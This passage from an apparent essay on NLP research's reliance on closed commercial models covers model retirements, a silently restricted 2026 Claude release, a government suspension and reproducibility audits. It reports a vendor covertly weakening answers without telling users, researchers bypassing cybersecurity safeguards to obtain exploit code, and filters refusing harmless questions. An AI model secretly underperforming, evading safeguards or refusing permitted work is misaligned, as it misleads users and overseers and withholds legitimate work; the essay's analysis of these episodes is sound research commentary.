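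The model lasted much longer than three days. On 2 June, ten weeks after the planned end, OpenAI reported a 15-minute partial failure in *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023), so at least one Codex model was still running. The *OpenAI Model Deprecation Guide*, written by an outside vendor, lists the code-davinci models among those that OpenAI would shut down on 4 January 2024. Microsoft also offered code-davinci-002 through Azure. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers could not create new deployments after 6 July 2023 but could keep existing ones until 5 July 2024.

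Approved researchers therefore probably had about nine more months of access, and some Azure customers had more than fifteen. But nobody planning an experiment in March 2023 could have counted on the extra time. OpenAI had never charged for Codex or presented it as a finished product, which partly excuses the short notice. The protest won a concession, but researchers who depend on a less popular model might not attract enough attention to win one.

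OpenAI now publishes rules in *Deprecations* on how much notice it gives before retiring a model. It may retire preview models, which have "preview" in their names, with as little as about two weeks' notice. If safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement, it promises as much notice as is reasonably possible. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated machines through OpenAI's sales team. Two weeks is enough to finish a small experiment, but a researcher studying a preview model could easily lose access before the paper's peer reviews arrive.

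### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several automatic filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. The same happened with attempts at distillation, training one model to imitate another's output.

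Anthropic treated requests about building advanced language models differently. Fable would still answer them, but less well than it could, and without telling the user. The company disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and gave examples that included requests for help with pre-training systems and designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic left this restriction out of its launch announcement.

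Nathan Lambert's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects on the day of the release, quotes the methods from the system card. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before it reached the model, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction with steering vectors, or fine-tune only a small number of its parameters.

Lambert, who works on open models and had most recently led work at the Allen Institute for AI, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic had not closed his account, and he could still ask Fable about training models, but he could not tell whether it was giving its best answer.

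Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. The effect on those organisations was larger than the first figure suggests. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the restriction would have affected at least 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build language models are likely to be heavy users.

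Anthropic gave safety, commercial and national-security reasons. In the system card, it said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It also pointed out its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, a rule it described as standard in the industry. It told Fortune it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their AI, for example by optimising their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

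In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the restriction because visible safeguards take time to make robust, since people can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden safeguards could be aimed more narrowly and released sooner, with few false alarms.

The secrecy was a particular problem for evaluation. A team comparing how well models debug training software might have recorded a low score for Fable and attributed it to the model's ability, when Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answers. If the model had openly refused, the team would at least have known that something had interfered with the test.

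On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert acknowledged that he could now test whether the restriction affected his work, but said users would trust the company less from then on. One of his readers reported that Fable's filters had flagged a question about an obscure machine-learning paper from 2012.

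The restriction itself remained. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while limiting everyone else's. In his view, AI would keep advancing and the gap between Anthropic and others would grow. Anthropic's safety argument answers this objection only if its safeguards are better than those of the people it restricts. Anthropic makes that judgement, and it benefits commercially from deciding that they are.

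### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Two days after Anthropic's apology, the US government issued an export-control directive that required the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected cybersecurity partners could use it. The suspension included foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US export control on a particular frontier AI model.

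Anthropic received the US government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The government had decided to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

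The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in showing that Fable posed no unusual danger.

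The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. It did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension, and was due to return to the major cloud platforms later.

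The classifier that Anthropic added to the restored service blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A team that tested Fable's programming ability on 11 June and again in July would have seen the same model name both times, even though the filters had changed.

The suspension's effect on research is harder to judge. Fable had been public for three days, so few projects could already have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models remained available. In a letter, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, saying it hurt people who defend computer systems (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). This shows that professionals wanted the model back, but not how much work they lost. A similar order would do far more damage if it covered an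 established model such as GPT-4o, which Dong and colleagues found in 6,502 NLP papers.

A narrower suspension would also have been awkward for universities. Greenberg Traurig warns companies that such an order can cover foreign employees who use a model indirectly, through software or an automated agent that calls its API. By the same reasoning, an American laboratory might have had to bar its foreign doctoral students from a shared account while their American colleagues kept using it.

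Similar episodes may follow. US officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that until Congress acts, American developers have to expect that the government can suspend their main products with little warning. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process.

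### Excluded countries and rival models

Most restrictions on researchers are permanent conditions of service rather than sudden decisions. OpenAI, for example, offers its API only in certain countries. Companies set such limits to comply with sanctions and export controls, to keep powerful models from hostile governments, and to avoid helping foreign competitors.

These limits do not keep closed models out of a country's research. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, more than half of recent papers from China used a closed model. Some of the researchers may have had co-authors abroad or used another company's service, but counts of papers cannot show how they got access. Exclusions may therefore harm researchers without foreign partners most.

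Companies also restrict what customers can do with a model's output. They ban using it to train rival models partly for commercial reasons, because this practice, called distillation, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without paying for all the research behind them. The ban is also meant to protect safety, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Lambert finds the companies' public evidence about distillation by Chinese developers too thin to be fully convincing.

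NLP researchers have difficulty deciding what counts as a rival. The adapters that the *Learning Self-Interpretation* project trained on Claude Sonnet's text help explain what happens inside other models, so it would be hard to call them competitors to Claude. A university that trained a general-purpose chatbot on Claude's answers and released the weights would find it much harder to argue that it wasn't competing, even if it never made money from the chatbot.

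Companies that fear copying also have a reason to withhold token probabilities, which researchers need for tests like the one about the camper's pillow. The probabilities show how a model ranked the possible next words, which is useful for training an imitation. Lambert suggests that reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer, are especially useful for distillation. The safety argument for withholding probabilities or traces is the same as the one for the ban on rival models.

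### Refusals and selected partners

Anthropic set Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who finds a small gap in the filters usually reaches only harmless material. The company made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users. It also has a commercial reason for caution, since serious misuse could drive customers away or lead to another government order.

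The biology filters were also strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched to Opus. That figure covers all users, and a team extracting facts from biology papers would probably see many more switches than a team translating novels.

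Even visible filters can distort a benchmark. Suppose a team tests Fable on 1,000 biology questions and the filters flag 300 of them. Suppose also that Fable would answer 90% of both flagged and unflagged questions correctly, and Opus 70%. If Opus answers the flagged questions, the score is 84% (630 + 210 correct answers). If the team's software receives refusals instead and counts them as wrong, the score is 63%. Neither score measures Fable's knowledge of biology, though both accurately describe what some users would get. The team can avoid the confusion by recording every switch and refusal and reporting them separately.

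Companies withhold some models from the public. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April 2026, as a preview for selected government and technology partners. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a blog post on AI and biology, reports that OpenAI gave its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind to partners working on biological defence. The safety argument for such releases is that defenders can use a new ability before attackers have it. Withholding a model can also protect a company's lead, because competitors cannot study or imitate a model they cannot use.

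Restricted access prevents independent researchers from checking what Anthropic says about Mythos 5. The company describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, but only partners it chose can test that claim.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

A safe harbour would protect researchers whose tests for dangerous behaviour might break a company's usage policy. The company would promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they tested its model in good faith and followed agreed rules, such as reporting serious flaws and protecting other users' data. Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, is more limited. It lets security researchers submit ways around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, but does not give them freedom to investigate whatever weakness they choose.

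Someone would still have to decide what counts as good faith. An independent panel would be a better judge than the company, which has an interest in the answer when a study embarrasses it. A safe harbour would also protect only people who already have access. It would not switch off the filters or help a researcher in an excluded country, and a company's promise cannot protect anyone from a government order.

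Lambert proposed that Anthropic give academics and people at nonprofits access to Fable without its safety filters, after checking who they are, so that they could study the model itself. The main risk is that someone could steal or misuse one of these accounts, and this risk grows with the number of people approved. If the company approves only a few, it may choose well-known laboratories and leave out the researchers with the fewest alternatives.

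The other weakness of vetted access is that the supplier controls it. OpenAI set the criteria for the Codex programme and could end the programme at any time. In June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 partners lost access along with everyone else, even though Anthropic had already approved them.

The third remedy is to preserve retired models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The company could therefore bring a retired model back later, but the promise does not oblige it to let anyone use the model. Dong and colleagues, citing Anthropic, write that the cost of keeping models available grows with the number of models.

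Researchers would gain more if companies also agreed to run preserved models on request, perhaps for a few weeks a year or for a fee that covers the cost. OpenAI's offer of dedicated machines comes closest, but developers must negotiate it individually and OpenAI does not guarantee it. A third of the closed-model papers in the audit used a model that its owner has since shut down, and stored weights would not help with those papers without such an arrangement.

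## Whether results obtained on company models can be reproduced

Suppose a team reports that GPT-4 correctly translated 80% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. Another team can try to reproduce this result by rerunning the experiment on the same version of GPT-4, or to replicate it with new programs or a different model. Even if anyone can rerun the experiment, the result may not support a general conclusion the first team drew from it, such as "language models can translate code", if the test was badly designed.

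### Papers whose models are gone

Dong and colleagues checked the closed models used in 20,575 papers against the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish. Of these papers, 14,723 (71.6%) used at least one version that its owner had deprecated by 24 June 2026, and 7,067 (34.3%) used at least one that its owner had shut down by then. In 1,348 papers (6.6%), the three companies had shut down every model of theirs that the paper used.

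Readers are most likely to misread the 71.6% figure, because a deprecated model keeps working until its owner shuts it down. Owners give widely varying notice before a shutdown, as these dates from the audit show.

| Version | Released | Retirement announced | Shut down | Total time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 13 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
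| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 13 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4.5 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |

Researchers could rerun experiments on the first version of GPT-4 for 33 months after OpenAI deprecated it. But GPT-4.5 preview was available for only 137 days, less than the average project length of 161 days in the survey by Hao and colleagues.

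If the companies keep to their shutdown dates, the share of papers with at least one shut-down model will rise from 34.3% to 71.6% by 11 December 2026, because every version that counted as deprecated in June is due to be shut down by then. The number of papers with a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Much of that increase probably came from OpenAI's announcement on 22 April 2026 that it would retire six versions, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the first version of GPT-4o.

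These counts are uncertain because researchers rarely report which version they used. Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models give an exact snapshot. Dong and colleagues assigned a dated release to another 58% based on a name such as "GPT-4", but could not date the remaining 28%. They therefore describe their results as lower bounds. If every paper they could not date had used a deprecated model, the share would be 85%.

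Some of their choices could also make the figures too high. When a paper gave only a model's general name, they used the retirement date of the whole model line, because companies usually retire a line all at once. But by 22 July 2026, OpenAI had announced the retirement of only the first of three versions of GPT-4o, so researchers who reported just "GPT-4o" may have used a version that was not deprecated. They also counted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which appears in 670 papers, as deprecated from the day Google released it. Leaving out that model would lower the 71.6% by at most 3.3 percentage points.

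A paper's main result may still be reproducible after one of the models it used is shut down. In 5,719 papers, the owners had shut down some but not all of the closed models used, so another team could still rerun part of the work. The missing model may have supplied only one row of a results table.

Researchers also stop using models that nobody has shut down. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them, using GPT-4.1-mini to separate papers that ran a model from those that only mentioned it. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak. Lifespan was 23% shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model from 2023 would have about a third of the lifespan of one from 2019.

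Newer models have a shorter record of use, which could exaggerate this trend. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, and the effect weakened only slightly when she required a longer period of observation. Open weights made little difference to a model's lifespan once she accounted for its release year, but they let people rerun old experiments after most researchers have stopped using the model.

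### What happened when a team tried to rerun experiments

Retired models are only one obstacle to reproducing a result. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences of 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. The team could run the experiments from only five papers.

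The researchers repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times or until the runs had cost about $500, sometimes running only part of the original study. From the repeated scores, they estimated a 95% range for each result and checked whether the published figure fell inside it. They partly reproduced two of the studies and failed to reproduce the other three. The table gives one result from each.

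| Task in the original paper | Published result | 95% range in the reruns | Verdict on the whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs (successful translations) | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising PHP code (score) | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns (score) | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws (precision) | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
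| Analysing Mac log files (score) | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 | Partly reproduced |

Dong and colleagues cite this work for the claim that none of 85 studies using OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. This overstates the finding, because 16 of the 85 studies did not use OpenAI's models and the team obtained new results for only five.

A mismatch also doesn't prove that the original figure was wrong. The researchers who translated Python programs had not reported which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose the one from June 2023. The original team may have used another version and correctly measured 79.9% on it. Unless the version is reported, nobody can tell whether the original figure was wrong or was correct for a different version.

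Even when a published figure matches repeated runs, the match can be weak evidence if the runs vary widely. In the study of security flaws, precision (the share of flagged programs that really had a flaw) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same model with one set of instructions. The published 75.2% falls within that range, but so would many other figures. Results were more stable in the log-file study, where the published figure fell within the range for 25 of 32 results and was close for most of the others.

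Among the 18 papers that had seemed ready to rerun, retired models affected five, missing files six, conflicts between software versions six, and errors in the code five. Some papers had several of these problems, some of which the team could fix. Of all 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to be useful. Nobody could have rerun those 50 from the published material, even if OpenAI had kept every model running.

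Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, found similar problems in a larger sample. They inspected 640 papers and their published materials, without rerunning the experiments, and found defects in all but 13.3%. Missing or broken code affected 35.5%, and unclear versions of models, data or software affected 32.2%. Code problems fell from 44.1% of papers in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025, while version problems rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025.

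The trends are hard to interpret because the newer papers came mainly from three top conferences, while the older ones came from a wider mix. The most common defect, restricted access or unclear licensing, affected 35.9% of papers. But Siddiq and colleagues include reliance on a proprietary tool in this category, so a paper could fall into it even if it documented its use of GPT-4 perfectly.

Both studies cover software engineering, and NLP researchers may share their code at a different rate. Still, the studies show that authors cause many failures to reproduce results that people might blame on suppliers.

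### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

A company can also sell a new version of a model under the old name. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks: deciding whether a number is prime, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. It reported that performance had fallen on the prime-number and coding tasks.

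Part of the change was in how the models responded to chain-of-thought prompting, a common technique that asks a model to work through a problem in steps. When asked whether 17,077 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 checked whether the number was even, found its square root, listed the smaller primes and tested whether any of them divided it. Asking for steps raised this version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points but made almost no difference to the June version (−0.1 points). GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, from −0.9 points in March to a gain of 15.8 in June. Advice on how to word prompts for one version could therefore be wrong for the next.

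Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress an ability that a model already has, so they expected a model's abilities to stay much the same between updates while its behaviour varied.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example was the test of prime numbers. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so answering "prime" every time would score 100% without any arithmetic. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite" (not prime). When Narayanan and Kapoor used 500 composite numbers instead, the decline from March to June disappeared.

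Some evidence conflicts with the claim that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March. In a version of their paper that covers both prime and composite numbers, Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that the model classified most of both kinds correctly that month. Differences in the prompts might explain the discrepancy.

On code, the newer GPT-4 differed by adding text that was not code to its answers. If a program runs such an answer without removing the extra text, the run fails even when the code is correct. This is a problem for a researcher who depends on that program, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 can write code.

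The reply matters more for interpreting the results than for reproducing them. Anyone who repeated a March experiment on the June snapshot could get very different numbers, whether or not the model had lost an ability. The study therefore shows that researchers need to report which snapshot they used. It does not show that a snapshot changes after its release, because it compared two dated snapshots.

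### Three obstacles to drawing conclusions

Michaelov and colleagues argue that results from a closed model often cannot support general conclusions, even while the model is still available. They describe three problems.

The first problem is versioning, because an experiment on a model is informative about later use only if the model's name still refers to the same system. ChatGPT changes regularly, and OpenAI has not always announced the changes. Some products also adjust their answers based on a user's earlier conversations. Running a model on different hardware or storing its weights less precisely can also affect its output, and companies rarely disclose such details.

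To solve this problem, a company would have to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give trustworthy assurances that it had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all of this. OpenAI does some of it. It offers dated snapshots and has stated that a "pinned model is stable", but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how far this holds in practice.

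Outsiders cannot tell which part of a closed product produced an answer, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. In earlier research, a language model did better at arithmetic with a calculator than alone. If a closed product improves at arithmetic, its model may have learned more, or the company may have added a calculator. The method for choosing each word from the model's probabilities also affects the text, and users can only partly control that method.

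Researchers outside a company cannot test its language model separately from the other components of the product. The company could solve this problem by offering the model on its own, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Until it does, researchers can draw conclusions about the product as a whole but not about the model inside it.

A closed model usually provides only text. Someone who tests a model on medical diagnoses needs to know the probability it assigned to each one. They can prompt the model to state a probability, but the stated figure may differ from the one it assigned.

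A similar difficulty arises in testing grammar. The most reliable test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two almost identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. With a closed model, researchers have to ask the model which sentence is correct instead, which also tests how well it answers questions about language. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models are better at this, so this test may make closed models look better than open-weight ones.

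The table summarises which goals each kind of model can serve, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system did something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if someone solves the versioning problem | Yes |
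| Compare models | Only if someone also solves the credit-assignment problem | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may take the training data or code |

The table does not show how large an error might be. If one closed model scores 40 points higher than another, an undisclosed change that shifts a score by one point hardly affects the finding. But outsiders cannot put a limit on the size of such changes. In the reruns by Angermeir and colleagues, the typical score for translating Python programs was 28 points below the published one.

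### Two claims, step by step

When researchers claim that a model can translate a Welsh poem into rhyming English, one good translation proves that it did so once. If they save the output and a Welsh speaker checks it, the evidence remains available after the company shuts the model down.

Readers will usually take "can" to mean more than that. If it means the model succeeds with most poems, the researchers have to test many poems on a stable version. If it means the language model succeeds unaided, they have to rule out that the product found an existing translation online. Under the Michaelov framework, any statement that a model has an ability is a general claim and needs this further evidence.

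Suppose researchers claim that model A beats model B because of its training. Both models are closed, and A scores 85% on a mathematics test while B scores 75%. The researchers first need to know that each score belongs to a stable, identifiable version of the model. They then have to show that the difference comes from the language models and not from, say, a calculator attached to A. Finally, they have to show that training explains the difference, because A may be larger or its training text may have contained the test questions.

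If A and B have open weights, the researchers can run fixed copies of both with the same instructions and no extra tools. This comparison supports the claim that A beats B but does not show why, because a model's weights do not reveal what text its makers trained it on.

Fully open models such as Pythia provide more of the missing information. The best evidence would come from training models that differ only in the feature of interest, and repeating the training from different random starting points, but this takes a lot of computing time. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B on four A100 GPUs would take 18 days at the fastest. At that speed, six runs one after another would take about three and a half months.

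### Should reviewers ask for closed baselines?

Researchers have long objected to requiring closed models as baselines because of these problems. In 2023, the NLP researcher Anna Rogers and colleagues argued that a model should not be a required baseline unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. When a new method loses to GPT-4, readers cannot tell whether the method is worse or whether GPT-4 had more parameters, more training data, or training data that included the test.

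Testing a company's model can make later test results less reliable. The company may train later models on what its users type, which could include the test questions. The next model might then score well because it has seen them.

ACL Rolling Review advises reviewers not to ask for closed baselines, but this does not stop authors from including closed models. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models.

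Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to consider it a valid reason for rejection if a paper draws general conclusions from a closed model without adequate justification. Dong and colleagues want authors to report a model's version and retirement status, but they do not want reviewers to reject papers over these items.

The stricter rule would keep more unsupported claims out of the literature, but it would be hardest on researchers who use an API because they have no GPUs. Michaelov and colleagues reply that if a study's conclusions are unreliable, it is unclear what anyone learns from it. They also note that companies now run open-weight models for customers at low prices, so researchers can often use these models without owning GPUs.

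One argument for using closed models in research is that researchers have to study the systems people use. Dong and colleagues agree that newly released closed models are sometimes the right thing to study. They attribute the high share of papers that used models since shut down partly to how quickly researchers adopt new systems. The need to study widely used systems justifies research on ChatGPT, but not requiring a ChatGPT score in a paper about training small models.

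Researchers can preserve some of the evidence by publishing every answer they received from a model. Suppose a team uses GPT-4o to label political posts as for or against a policy. After OpenAI shuts the model down, other researchers can still correct mistakes in the human labels, recalculate the accuracy and see which posts GPT-4o got wrong. But they cannot test different instructions or new posts, and they have to trust that the answers came from the version the team named.

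A model's saved answers make a baseline score fairly easy to verify later, because researchers mostly need to check how the original team calculated it. They are less useful in a study of how a model responds to different wordings, because the next experiment usually needs new answers.

A third argument is that open-weight models also give varying results. Their output can depend on random choices between words, the type of GPU, the software version and the precision of the stored weights. A developer can also update a model or remove it from a download site. Researchers can handle most of these problems by keeping a copy of the model, recording their settings and repeating each experiment. For their own audit, Dong and colleagues reported the exact revision of Gemma 4 and the software versions they used, and set the model to always choose the most probable next word. With a closed model,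 researchers can repeat the runs and report the variation, but they cannot see or control many of its causes.

### A checklist and its limits

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that authors would complete for each model they use. For every model, they would report:

- the exact name and version
- its role in the study
- the dates on which they used it
- the prompts
- the settings for generating text
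- the number of runs and how much the results varied

If a company ran the model, authors would also report how they accessed it, whether it is still available, what others can do once it is retired, and how much they used it and spent on it. If they ran the model themselves, they would also report the hardware, the computing time, and the exact files and software.

Several of these items already appear in other checklists. Dong and colleagues compared their checklist with four others, including the ACL's, and none of the four includes the two items about retirement. The ACL's checklist also covers model versions only partly and has no item on when authors used a model.

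To show how the retirement items work, they describe an imaginary study that sends 45,000 requests to the first version of GPT-4o, at a cost of $11.25. The imaginary researchers report that OpenAI plans to shut down this version on 23 October 2026. They publish all the model's answers and acknowledge that after that date nobody will be able to rerun the experiment exactly.

The question about retirement is useful because it comes while authors can still save the model's answers, or run the same test on an open-weight model and report both scores. Siddiq and colleagues also recommend that every study of a proprietary model include at least one open model. Later researchers can then rerun the test on the open model and use it as a starting point for a replication, though this does not make the original experiment repeatable.

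Authors could also complete the item by stating that an exact rerun will be impossible. This would tell readers about the problem but make the experiment no easier to reproduce. The hidden instructions and missing probabilities that Michaelov and colleagues describe would also remain obstacles, because authors cannot report what a company does not tell them.

Researchers may fill in a checklist honestly and still name the wrong model. Some use models through intermediary services that pass requests on to many companies. Dong and colleagues cite research suggesting that some of these services provide a different model from the one they advertise. Researchers can report which service they used, but they may be unable to check which model it ran.

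A checklist also does not guarantee that the published code works. Authors fill in the checklist themselves, so it offers less assurance than the badges some conferences award after reviewers have examined a paper's code and data. Yet Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers with a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later.

The checklist also comes too late for most of the papers in the audit. Researchers who kept records of their requests could still add the missing versions, but a team that wrote only "ChatGPT" in 2023 and kept no records may no longer know which model it tested.

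## Whether dependence changes which questions are studied

A researcher who depends on a company can still choose every question freely. Someone who runs Llama every day, for example, may be studying exactly what they would have studied with a university's model. Evidence of dependence is therefore not enough to show capture, in which private interests change what a field studies or concludes.

Aitken and colleagues describe corporate capture as private industry using its influence to affect research, government policy or news coverage. In research, a company can influence the findings or the choice of questions, and it can change the questions without interfering with any results. Aitken and colleagues consider capture exceedingly difficult to prove without either a comparison with what would have happened otherwise or evidence of intent, which often emerges only through lawsuits.

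### Four claims and the evidence they need

The argument that dependence on companies leads to capture combines four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cost and access rule out some experiments | Prices, refusals and projects that researchers gave up |
| Researchers choose other topics as a result | Similar researchers choosing different topics because their access differs |
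| The topics they choose suit the suppliers | A benefit to the companies, and no equally good explanation for the pattern |
| The field would otherwise have studied something else | A similar field that did not depend on companies |

A doctoral student who cannot afford to pre-train a model might study the grammatical mistakes of small models instead. Cost has then changed the student's topic, but no company gains much from it. A professor might study new ways of wording prompts because the subject interests her. Her work may help OpenAI sell its models, but she might have done the same work if a public laboratory had built the models.

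Nobody can directly observe the last comparison, because there is only one history of NLP.

### Experiments that cost too much

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues argued against limiting large-scale training to industry laboratories, warning that researchers would have to change topic. They also expected groups with money and results to attract more of both, while groups without their own machines would have to rent them from cloud companies.

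Strubell and colleagues gave an example from machine translation, where another team had used an automated search to find a better model design. The search raised the best English-to-German result by 0.1 points on BLEU, a scale that compares a program's translations with human ones. They estimated that the search cost at least $150,000 in rented computing, while training one large translation model of the usual design cost less than $1,000. A university group could therefore afford to work on translation, but not by that method.

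The most expensive projects soon became much less affordable for universities. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis compared the estimated cost of training one large model with the annual research budgets of American universities. The cost was about equal to the budget of a university at the edge of the top 15%, and about a hundred times the median university's budget.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable machine-learning models and identified those in the top quarter for computing power used in training, among models of their time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and academic institutions alone built one.

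Cost rules out some experiments, above all the training of very large models. It also limits smaller projects, since more than half of the respondents to the ACL's 2021 survey had gone without an important experiment because they lacked computing power. Suppliers rule out other experiments, whatever a researcher's budget, when they withhold a model's token probabilities or refuse requests on a topic.

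### Whether academics move to other topics

Besiroglu and colleagues examined whether academics had moved away from expensive subjects. Using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, they followed the 25 largest subfields of machine learning from 2012 to 2021, covering about 1.2 million publications. They had no record of how much computing power each paper used, so they counted words in the abstracts that suggest large-scale computing, such as "GPU", "billion", "massive" and "expensive".

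For every 10% increase in these words in a subfield, the proportion of papers written by academics alone fell by 1.73%. The fall was larger in NLP (2.43%), language modelling (2.76%) and machine translation (2.18%). Over the same years, the words became 33.0% more common in company abstracts and 17.8% more common in academic ones.

The words in an abstract are a rough guide to computing power. The list includes "memory", "size" and "costs", so an abstract about saving memory on a cheap GPU would count toward the total. Besiroglu and colleagues tried other reasonable lists and found the same general pattern.

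The share of papers on a subject written by academics alone can fall without any academic changing topic. If academics alone write 90 of 100 papers in one year and 120 of 150 a few years later, their share drops from 90% to 80% even though they wrote more papers. The share also drops if a professor keeps the same topic but takes on a co-author from Google, because the paper is no longer by academics alone.

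Besiroglu and colleagues also describe a shift toward studying models that companies had released. They counted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that studied or modified BERT or its close relatives, excluding those that only used BERT for comparison. The number rose from 20 in 2019 to 34 in 2020 and 65 in 2021. The conference was growing too, so the share of papers only doubled, from 1.4% to 2.8%. The count did not separate academic authors from company ones, so it shows that a released model can create its own research topic, but not that universities took it up.

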